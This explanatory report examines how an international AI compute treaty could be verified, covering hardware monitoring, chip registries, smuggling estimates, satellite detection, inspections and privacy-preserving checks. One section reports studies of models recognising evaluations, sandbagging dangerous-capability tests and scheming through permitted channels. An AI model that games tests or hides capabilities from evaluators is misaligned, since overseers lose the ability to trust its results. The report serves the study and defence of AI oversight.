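Power meters are much simpler to install, and operators already use them. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready for spotting large amounts of computing, but on its own it cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that also uses network and processor data has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative conditions. Nobody had systematically tested it against operators who deliberately disguise their work, though Kimpson's electric-current monitor showed that such disguises can work.

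A Verifier can also test whether a machine's memory is as empty as its operator claims. The Verifier fills all the free space with random data, then requests random pieces of it under a very short deadline. A server can read its own memory in roughly 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. A late reply suggests that the data was stored elsewhere and that the memory held something undeclared. Cankaya estimates that filling the fast memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and that filling their disks would take hours. To his knowledge, nobody has shown that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from another's this way.

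The chips could also produce the records themselves. An H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile operator. The H100 also has a "trusted execution environment", a protected area that can issue a signed statement about the software running inside it. Ansari found that, as of April 2026, Nvidia's version did not support jobs spread across several chips, so it could not be used to check frontier training. Similar protected areas in Intel's processors have been broken repeatedly.

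New chips could do better. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses mechanisms that could report how much compute a job used without exposing private details. One design that Ansari reviews would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, using under 1 percent of its transistors, and another would put a separate monitoring processor in a tamper-proof case. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

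Cankaya would give very low priority to chips that both sides must trust. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which leaves the layout looking normal and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Ansari replies in effect that tampering need only be detectable, as in nuclear inspections, not impossible. Even so, an agreement signed in the next few years would have to work mostly with chips that already exist, which favours taps and recomputation.

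### The pilots at Amodo and Lucid Computing

Two companies are trying to turn these ideas into working systems. One of them, the hardware engineering firm Amodo, is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo also works on packet hashing, power analysis and memory wiping, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which includes no results from the pilot.

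Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a different test, on two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute. The servers will run the institute's ordinary work while Lucid's equipment gathers evidence about where the chips are, what they are doing, and which model they have loaded. One component signs records of power use, another monitors and limits network traffic, and the processors' protected areas provide evidence of which model is loaded. A further device inside the cluster compares this evidence with the operator's signed list of jobs. Unlike Cankaya's system, Lucid's does not keep a full copy of the traffic, so a Verifier could not later replay any request it chose. Lucid plans to develop recomputation separately.

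The institute will also try to defeat the system by faking power readings, forging the chips' signed statements, hiding network traffic and tampering with the hardware. Lucid will not review the test plan in advance, and the two have agreed to publish the results even if they are bad. This independent testing may be the most valuable part of the project, because most published verification schemes have never been seriously attacked. According to Lucid, Amodo concluded in its own review of the field that attacks on recomputation systems have not started, and that work on securing the recomputation servers and on installing taps reliably is not on track.

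Lucid aims to predict the amount of computing from power readings to within 10 percent. That would help catch crude lies, but it is too imprecise to enforce a strict cap. If all the readings for the fictional state's 500,000 chips were 10 percent too low, the state could hide 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, which is 17 times a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The project is due to take 18 months, and Lucid's description gives a plan but no results. Lucid says that sixteen chips are not a frontier cluster, that nobody has solved scaling to 100,000, and that the system is not ready for a treaty. It also offers outside researchers a cabinet for testing power, network and physical checks, but its guide to the site does not guarantee any GPUs.

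### When the declaration is true but the test is weak

Suppose an agreement requires every large model to pass a test for dangerous biological knowledge. The Verifier reruns the test and confirms that the declared weights, given the declared questions, produce exactly the declared answers. This establishes that the model passed. But if the model withheld knowledge because it recognised the test, the rerun will reproduce the same misleading answers.

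The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on 2 December. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. In 96 percent of runs in one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated (reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026, a Chinese news article on the study).

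A model that wonders whether it is in a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, so the 96 percent figure does not mean that 96 percent of the results are wrong. In 43 percent of the transcripts from Anthropic's own audit, readings from inside Mythos 5.2 linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticizes the company for saying almost nothing about how those choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, a Verifier cannot correct the test results for the effect of this awareness.

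The problem is worst for tests of deception and other behaviour that a model might have reason to hide. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for such behaviour, warns that a model's awareness of being tested could weaken the evidence. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Under a treaty, a state that wanted to keep a dangerous model could train it to do badly on anything that looked like the agreed test, and then truthfully declare the weights, the test and the score.

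The Verifier could make this harder by keeping the questions secret until the Prover has committed to the weights, and by varying their style. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that policymakers keep models' reasoning readable by humans, give outside testers meaningful access, and strengthen safeguards after release. The committed records could help with safeguards after release, because software in the sealed facility could examine samples of the model's ordinary work, which looks less like a test. Even then, as another commenter on Cankaya's draft pointed out, a scheming model could act through permitted channels and leave records that pass every hash check. Someone would still have to recognise that the activity in these accurate records is harmful.

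## How could undeclared computing be found?

A Verifier can look for undeclared computing by tracing where each AI chip went after it left the factory, or by searching for the buildings that hold the chips. Rerunning declared work would not reveal a data centre that a state has left off its list.

Scher and Thiergart have more confidence in tracking chips than in looking for data centres. They think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, but it would have to obtain the chips first, and fewer than 20 factories make them. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate. When they wrote in 2024, more than 80 percent of the electricity used by data centres went to ordinary computing rather than AI, and some data centres run classified government networks. Demands to inspect every large data centre would therefore cause many disputes over buildings with no AI chips in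 them. Scher and Thiergart still recommend monitoring both chips and data centres, because each method can detect what the other misses.

### Following chips from the factory

AI chip production depends almost entirely on TSMC for processors, ASML for the lithography machines that print the circuits, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for high-bandwidth memory. Another chokepoint is advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. Koopmanschap and Barten report that TSMC also dominates packaging, with no rival of comparable scale.

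Monitors could compare the quantities at each step. If a packaging plant received enough memory for 1.2 million chips and reported a million finished ones, they could ask what happened to the rest of the memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes the research group's public database, which estimates how much of the world's processor, memory and packaging supply the leading chip designers use. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues add that inspectors inside a chip factory could work out its maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines.

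A chip registry would record each chip's serial number and track the chip from the factory to a server maker and then to a data centre. Inspectors there could check the serial numbers in the racks against the registry. For chips already sold, Scher and colleagues propose collecting the last few years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors and letting international inspectors check a sample.

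With a good registry, the Verifier would know how many new chips exist, who bought them and where each one should be. The Verifier can confirm that a chip is still there only if someone checks in person or the chip reports its own position. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which servers around the world send signals to a chip and time its replies. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's signal must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This works only if nobody can extract the chip's secret key and use it to reply from another device, and existing chips may not be secure enough to prevent that.

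A registry also doesn't record who uses a chip over a network, what they use it for, or any chips from factories outside the system. The last gap matters most for China, which makes its own AI chips, though a shortage of memory limits how many. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. That would still be a lot of chips, so monitors should track memory as well as finished processors.

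### How many chips can anyone account for?

Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to an owning company. It had identified the sites of only 15 percent, about 3 million chips, although that project looked only for large data centres that are visible in public sources. (The article *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a very similar Epoch total in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips may be different.)

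The 4.5 million chips without a traced owner include about 1.1 million that Epoch attributes to China as a whole. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

If a million H100s were used for one training run at 40 percent of peak speed, they would perform 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ a day. They would reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the loosest of the published training limits, in about 29 days, and 10²⁵ FLOP in seven hours. A state willing to wait a year could reach 10²⁷ FLOP with 80,000 H100s.

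But chips can be unaccounted for without being hidden. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the estimates come from company disclosures, analysts and media reports, and that they mostly count a chip when its maker delivers it, often to a firm that assembles servers. Weeks or months can pass before the chip is running in a data centre. Many owners may be universities or small cloud companies that analysts had no reason to name. The missing chips are also unlikely to be together, since a million H100s in one place would draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Koopmanschap and Barten use the number of missing chips as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but it provides very little evidence about whether any such cluster exists.

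These totals go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. If the untraced share stays the same, untraced computing power will grow as fast as the total.

### What smuggling shows about chip tracking

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and investigators have gained much experience tracing smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total computing power.

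Epoch made the estimate in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Separately, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one sold. The first method gave about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but both figures depend on guesses. For the first, Epoch had to assume what share of smuggling is detected, and its range ran from 10 to 80 percent.

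Comparing a company's chip imports with the chips installed at its sites can reveal that some are unaccounted for. In one of the largest cases, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of some 86,000 at its sites. The difference of about 50,000 is suspicious but does not establish where the chips are, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of them went to China.

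Comparing two countries' customs records can reveal signs of chip smuggling, though it doesn't identify particular chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though customs offices can also classify or value the same goods differently. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 individual shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

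A treaty would require chip makers and customs offices to open their records, so tracking chips should work better than it has under export controls. But hundreds of thousands of chips would already be in the wrong place when the treaty began, and the registry would have no record of where they went.

### Looking for the buildings

Large AI data centres are easy to recognise in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists features visible at 50-centimetre resolution, including large flat-roofed halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and cooling towers with big circular fans. In its two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, some company announcements did not match what was on the ground. Satellite images do not show the chips, however, so analysts have to infer the computing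 power from the surrounding buildings and equipment.

In August 2026, Epoch AI's analysts judged that a building at Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, was operating, partly because coloured streaks in the satellite image showed that cooling fans were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents and the power of its computing equipment at 170 megawatts. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly twice the figure for Nvidia's H100 systems. An analyst who knew only the power and assumed the site used H100s would have overestimated its computing capacity by a factor of about two.

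Public information about Chinese sites is still limited. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds, because the data cover only some systems and China discloses little.

Smaller sites are harder to find because their cooling equipment looks ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | Where else it appears |
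|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, but the evidence for this threshold is slight. It comes from one program, written by Joshua Clymer, that classified buildings from satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. It was not tested on sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. They acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, and that more effort or an intelligence agency's better equipment might find smaller sites.

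The threshold also assumes that nobody is trying to hide computing. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They say deliberate concealment has not been studied enough.

A state might try to hide a data center on the seabed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically possible underwater, but only for a well-resourced state that accepts large costs and delays. The biggest obstacle is that large training runs need frequent hands-on repairs. They think other states would be most likely to notice such a site during construction and maintenance, and might miss it completely while it was running. They consider a hidden site on land much more likely.

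### Power records and false leads

Data centres use a lot of electricity at a fairly constant rate, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. A Verifier with access to utility records could look for this pattern. Scher and colleagues think states would share electricity data more readily than most intelligence, because it is less sensitive. Large sites also need transmission lines or their own generators, which are visible in satellite images. The generators may not be next to the data centre. For its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, xAI installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

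Many other businesses also have a constant demand for electricity, including smelters, chemical plants, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A small cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, which Scher and Thiergart compare to the consumption of 5,500 American homes.

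Suppose a country has 1,000 sites with a steady power demand of around 10 megawatts, and one of them is an undeclared AI data centre. If an analysis of power records flags that site and 5 percent of the others, the Verifier has 51 sites to check. If satellite images then rule out 95 percent of the 50 false positives, two or three remain besides the data centre, which is few enough to visit. The list shrinks this much only if the two methods make different mistakes. Both would probably flag a cryptocurrency mine, which also has steady demand and industrial cooling.

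Nuclear test-ban negotiators had a similar problem in the early 1960s. According to an article in War on the Rocks, seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and the inspections that might have told them which it was could also be used for spying. The two sides left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty.

A visit would be more decisive for AI. Scher and colleagues point out that anyone inside a large data centre can see immediately what it is. Wasil and colleagues suggest short-notice inspections when a party has grounds for suspicion, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Baker and colleagues would use satellite images, news reports, social media posts and documents from suppliers of data-centre equipment to choose which sites to inspect.

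### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

People who know about a secret project can reveal who ordered it and what it is for, which can't be seen from outside the building. They are also useful for finding small sites, which satellites tend to miss, although fewer people know about those sites.

The chance that someone reports an undeclared site depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 200 people knew and each independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be an 87 percent chance of at least one report that year. With 20 people, the chance would be 18 percent. These figures are invented, and a state would choose staff who were less likely than average to talk.

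Governments can encourage reporting by offering rewards. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million between them. Those three reported a company to their own government, whereas an engineer who reports a government's secret data centre to foreigners may face prison for espionage. The offer would therefore need to include protection abroad, probably for the engineer's family too.

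A state could also stop its employees from contacting anyone. Regular interviews, which Wasil and colleagues recommend, would at least let inspectors speak to staff in person. They would be most useful for checking details that are hard to rehearse, such as where a team of chip specialists went after leaving a declared site. But a nervous or inconsistent answer is weak evidence, since people forget things and may have unrelated secrets to protect.

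Intelligence agencies can recruit agents, intercept messages and trace payments without the other state's permission. Financial records may reveal a large purchase of servers by a company with no obvious use for them. Network monitoring is less promising, because the heaviest traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but also flood agencies with noise and disinformation, which would make human sources more important. But human sources can lie or repeat rumours, and a rival may feed them false information. Even an accurate report of a secret data centre may concern a military site that the agreement allows.

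### Computing that the agreement does not reach

A state can use chips that it does not own in another country. Fortune (2025), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the story. According to another Fortune (2025) report, the United States had asked Malaysia that same month to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. Even perfect monitoring of shipments would not have revealed the engineers' work, because it did not involve moving any chips.

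AI companies commonly rent computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use, so an ownership registry would list most of it under cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate actual use, but it covers only five developers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that nobody outside the cloud companies appears to know how much computing Chinese customers rent.

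Governments could require cloud companies to identify their large customers and report how much computing each one uses. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses American computing without such a rule. US licences for exporting some advanced chips to China are a partial precedent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), they required exporters to document the chips' downstream users and prevent unauthorised remote access. Parties to an agreement could extend this by counting all the computing that their companies and agencies use, wherever the chips are. They would still need the cloud company's records to check the count, and the company may be in a country that has not signed.

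Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. An agreement between those two would leave out about 18 percent. That share of the worldwide total of 20.2 million chips is about 3.6 million, far more than the million that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced. The two governments would also need help from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, where TSMC, two of the three memory makers and ASML are based. Those suppliers' governments could refuse to let chips go to any country that did not accept monitoring. Non-parties would then have trouble building up new stocks, although they would keep the chips they already had.

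The last difficulty is that a developer may not need all its chips in one place. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centres of 5,000 each, which would keep every site below the 10-megawatt threshold for satellite detection. They suggest that a determined state could afford to split the training run even if this made it 30 percent more expensive.

It is less certain how well training across several sites would work for frontier models. Google trained early versions of its Gemini model across several data centres, but over its own very fast network. To test the method that cuts traffic between sites a hundredfold, Google DeepMind's researchers used models with 35 million to 4 billion weights, Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 398*. A trillion-weight model is 250 times larger than the biggest of those.

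Splitting the chips up also gives the Verifier more chances to find some of them. If each of the 20 sites independently had a 5 percent chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 64 percent. One small site might look like a minor breach, so the Verifier would have to work out that it belonged to something larger. The registry could help, because if it had included the 100,000 chips, they would be missing from the count however widely the state scattered them.

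## Can a state be inspected without giving its secrets away?

An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a state is keeping an agreement may also learn things that would help a rival attack that state or copy its technology. Governments have refused inspections because of this transparency-security trade-off, even when they had no forbidden weapons to hide. Several designs for AI verification would have machines examine the secrets and release only the kind of answer both sides agreed to in advance. These designs seem plausible, but nobody has yet built one that the United States and China could both trust with their most sensitive models.

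### Why monitoring can reveal too little or too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though arms races are expensive and a state can prove its restraint by letting a rival inspect it.

Their explanation is a model with two states, a Prover and a Verifier. The Prover can work secretly on a new weapon. The Verifier watches, and can respond to what it sees or fears by attacking, imposing sanctions or arming itself. The two can instead agree that the Prover won't arm and the Verifier will give it better terms in their other disputes.

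Let *q* be the chance that secret work produces the weapon in a given period, and *t* the chance that monitoring catches work that has not yet succeeded. If we ignore the model's discount on future payoffs, the Prover stays honest when

[*q* + (1 − *q*)*t*] × *S* ≥ *q* × *G* − *c*

Here *S* is the value the deal creates compared with its collapse, *G* is what the weapon would be worth to the Prover compared with being punished, and *c* is the cost of trying to build it. The left side is the Prover's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. The left side includes *q* because a finished weapon also ends the deal.

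With invented values of 10 percent for *q*, 10 for *S*, 50 for *G* and 1 for *c*, the Prover stays honest if *t* is at least one third. If the weapon is worth 100, *t* must be at least 89 percent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Satellites and spies can sometimes meet it on their own. Otherwise the Prover has to let the Verifier in.

But inspections can also give the Verifier a reason to break the deal. Suppose the deal is worth 100 to the Verifier. Betraying the Prover would be worth 80 without inspections, and 5 more for every ten percentage points that inspections add to *t*, because inspectors also learn where the Prover is weak. Once *t* passes 40 percent, the Verifier does better by betraying the Prover. This 40 percent maximum is the security requirement. In the first example, any *t* between 33 and 40 percent satisfies both states. In the second, the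 Verifier needs 89 percent but the Prover can safely allow only 40, so there is no deal.

The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether the Prover was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The Verifier could demand perfect monitoring, which would expose any cheating as soon as it began, and the Prover would lose nothing by agreeing. The model leaves out false alarms and the cost of inspections, both of which matter for AI. Still, it suggests that designers should concentrate on reducing what inspectors learn by accident.

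### Three cases from arms control

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still kept obstructing inspectors. They wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also where he lived, and to the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people who were planning a coup. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if Iraq could have proved it had disarmed without endangering Saddam, it would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. The claim about the war is debatable, since Washington might have wanted Saddam gone even if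 he had disarmed.

A state may want to hide its weakness as much as its strength, even from its allies. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies and newspapers could easily follow. They did not limit armies or air forces, because factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Inspections could have helped, and had worked in Germany after 1918. But Britain's navy department warned that inspectors would discover that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Britain had promised to help defend France, and feared that the French would see how little the promise was worth.

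The Cold War shows that better procedures can ease the trade-off between inspection and secrecy. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized it could not accept such inspections itself. In the second round of talks, it asked for continuous access to only one Soviet missile factory, with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided their generals' objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting military power. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

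The arms races in these cases account for nearly 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The documents do show that officials in very different governments worried about this trade-off.

### Where AI falls

Research on dual-use technology suggests that the trade-off between verification and secrecy is worse when military uses closely resemble civilian ones, because a Verifier has to look harder to tell them apart. It is also worse when the technology is widely spread through the economy and the armed forces, because inspectors then see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

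Warships were used in many kinds of naval operation but looked different from merchant ships, so intelligence agencies could count them from outside. Nuclear fuel plants look much the same whether they supply a power station or a bomb, but they are few and isolated, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. States therefore accepted quite intrusive nuclear inspections. By the 1970s, anti-satellite weapons were hard to tell from peaceful spacecraft, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Inspecting satellites would also have exposed a great deal about military communications and spying. Several rounds of American and Soviet talks on these weapons failed.

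AI as a whole belongs in the same category as anti-satellite weapons. The same chips, and often the same model, can help a bank find fraud or an army choose targets, and neither the building nor the hardware shows which. AI is also spreading into offices, laboratories, intelligence agencies and weapons, so a data centre may hold secrets from all of them.

However, an agreement does not have to cover AI as a whole. A cap on the size of training runs applies equally to military and civilian models, so a Verifier can check it without knowing what a model is for. The largest runs also need many chips in relatively few places. Such a cap is closer to a limit on producing nuclear material than to a ban on turning that material into weapons. Coe and Vaynman think the production limit is easier to inspect, because weapons work is small, quick and easy to hide on military bases. Harack and colleagues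 similarly think states could verify rules on data centres after about five years of serious effort, but rules on AI weapons only to a limited extent.

A training cap is still harder to inspect without exposing secrets than nuclear limits are. A data centre that trains models may also handle confidential data for millions of customers, while nuclear plants rarely hold anyone else's secrets. If better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a dangerous model, a useful cap will have to cover more and smaller sites, including some that do sensitive work.

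### What an AI inspection could expose

| Secret | What a rival could do with it | Who would gain most |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the finished model without paying to train it | The state with weaker models |
| Algorithms and training methods | Train better models on the chips it already has | The state with weaker methods |
| Customer data | Read companies' plans and people's private conversations | Intelligence agencies and business competitors |
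| Military and intelligence uses | Learn what the other side can do, and what it cannot | Either state, especially in a crisis |
| The site's own weaknesses | Cut its power, sabotage its cooling or break into its network | Whoever might attack it |

A model's weights are the most valuable single file, but they are large, so guards have some chance of noticing a theft. A new training method, by contrast, might fit into a few sentences that an inspector could remember. Harack and colleagues point out that operators cannot erase an inspector's memory after an inspection the way they can erase a computer's.

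Two states with equal inspection rights can benefit unequally. If one state's methods are a year behind and its inspectors bring home the leader's methods, the effect is like tripling its chips, at the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite. The leader learns only about methods it has already improved on, so it might reasonably refuse an exchange that looks fair in the treaty text.

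The laggard has reasons to refuse inspections too. Like Britain between the wars, it might not want anyone to know how far behind it is. Inspections also reveal more about a closed society, because less about it is already public. Coe and Vaynman found that this made the Soviet Union more reluctant than the United States to accept inspectors. In an AI agreement, the United States might worry most about its companies' algorithms, while China might worry most about what else inspectors could see on their way to the chips.

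If a rival's spies already have a secret, an inspection that exposes it does no further harm. But a government seldom knows which of its secrets its rivals have, and officials who guard secrets are unlikely to assume that theirs have been stolen.

### Letting machines look instead of people

States could use a neutral inspector who reports only whether each side is complying. This would solve the problem if both sides trusted the inspector to be impartial and to keep spies out, but the UN's inspectors in Iraq failed to keep spies out. A machine has some advantages over a human inspector, because both sides can read its code before it runs and can design it to release one answer and delete the rest.

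*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a follow-up to Coe and Vaynman's work, argues that a monitoring tool makes agreements easier if it collects only the agreed facts and the inspected state can confirm this. The paper calls this property "demonstrable control". Such a tool cannot help when the agreed fact is itself the secret. A treaty that requires a state to reveal where its bases are gives the other side a list of targets, however carefully inspectors behave.

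Harack and colleagues suggest a partial solution to this problem for military AI chips. Both sides would inspect a small data centre built into a shipping container, then seal it. The Prover could move it to a secret location, and equipment inside would keep sending evidence that nobody had tampered with the data centre. The Verifier would know what the chips were doing but not where they were. The signals might still reveal the location, for example through background noise, so the design needs more work.

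**Confidential computing** is the remedy closest to ordinary use. Cloud companies developed it so that customers could run private work on someone else's machines. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a version for Nvidia's recent chips in which the hardware encrypts a job's memory with keys that the machine's operating system never holds. As on the H100, a signed statement identifies the software, so a distant party can check it before sending any data. The signature traces back to the manufacturer. The encryption also covers the links between the chips in one machine, which goes further than the version Ansari reviewed in April. However, a frontier training run uses thousands of machines.

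The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AISI and Anthropic have shown that organizations can inspect each other's code and then run it on both sides' private data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks existing confidential computing is probably good enough to start checking commercial models this way, but would not count on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China.

One reason is that the owner of a machine can take it apart. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, notes that the system is not designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip's package to probe its memory. Another reason is that China would have to trust an American company's signing key to verify what an Nvidia chip was running, and the United States would have the same problem with chips from Huawei.

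**A mutually verified data centre** would reduce the need to trust either side's facilities. In the proposal by Harack and colleagues, it would be in a neutral country. Both states would inspect the equipment before it was switched on and monitor it afterwards, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. Each might keep the right to wipe or destroy the memory if someone attacked the building. The Prover would bring its records there, and the machines would check them against hashes (short codes that no longer match if a record is changed) that the Verifier received when the work was done.

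The Prover would still have to let its most valuable files leave the country, at least in encrypted form. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya, favours sealed evaluation rooms inside the Prover's own data centres, so that the files never leave. But there would then be many rooms to guard instead of one, and a leak from any of them could be serious.

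**An isolated evaluation room** has precedents in nuclear arms control. A system called CIVET analysed radiation from a warhead and showed inspectors only a pass or a fail, which protected the warhead's design. For AI, Cankaya proposes at least three small groups of computers, connected to the outside only by a few guarded optical fibres. The Prover would supply one group, the Verifier another and a third party the last. Each group would run the same check on the same data, and an answer would leave the room only if all the groups agreed. The setup might fit into three server racks.

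**Zero-knowledge proofs** could eventually make the room unnecessary. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and you want to convince a colour-blind friend that their colours differ. He shows you the balls, puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You then tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you would be guessing, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

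For AI, the Prover would show that it knows some secret data *w*, such as a model's weights, for which *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*, where the calculation *C*, the input *x* and the result *y* are all public. The Verifier would learn nothing more about *w*. Most current methods for AI hide the weights but require the model's architecture to be public, which frontier companies would dislike. They also use whole-number arithmetic, and nobody has yet worked out how to reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips inside such a proof.

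In the published tests, the computing needed for each of these proofs grows more slowly than the model does. If that trend continues, a model 100 times larger would need about ten times as much computing per proof. But a proof that one calculation took place does not show that the same chips did nothing else, so the Verifier would still need some way to check what they did the rest of the time.

### Was this model trained within the limit?

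Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁵ operations, and the Prover has trained a model with 500 billion weights on three trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took 6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹², or 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The Prover wants to show that it stayed under the cap without revealing either number. Cankaya designed his system mainly for checking answers to users, but it might be extended to training roughly like this:

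1. During training, monitoring equipment hashes the starting weights, the code, the data and the saved checkpoints. The Verifier receives only the hashes.
2. After training, the Verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choices into the evaluation room through a fibre that carries light in one direction only.
3. The Prover loads the matching records and a full list of the training steps. Each group of computers confirms that the records produce the right hashes.
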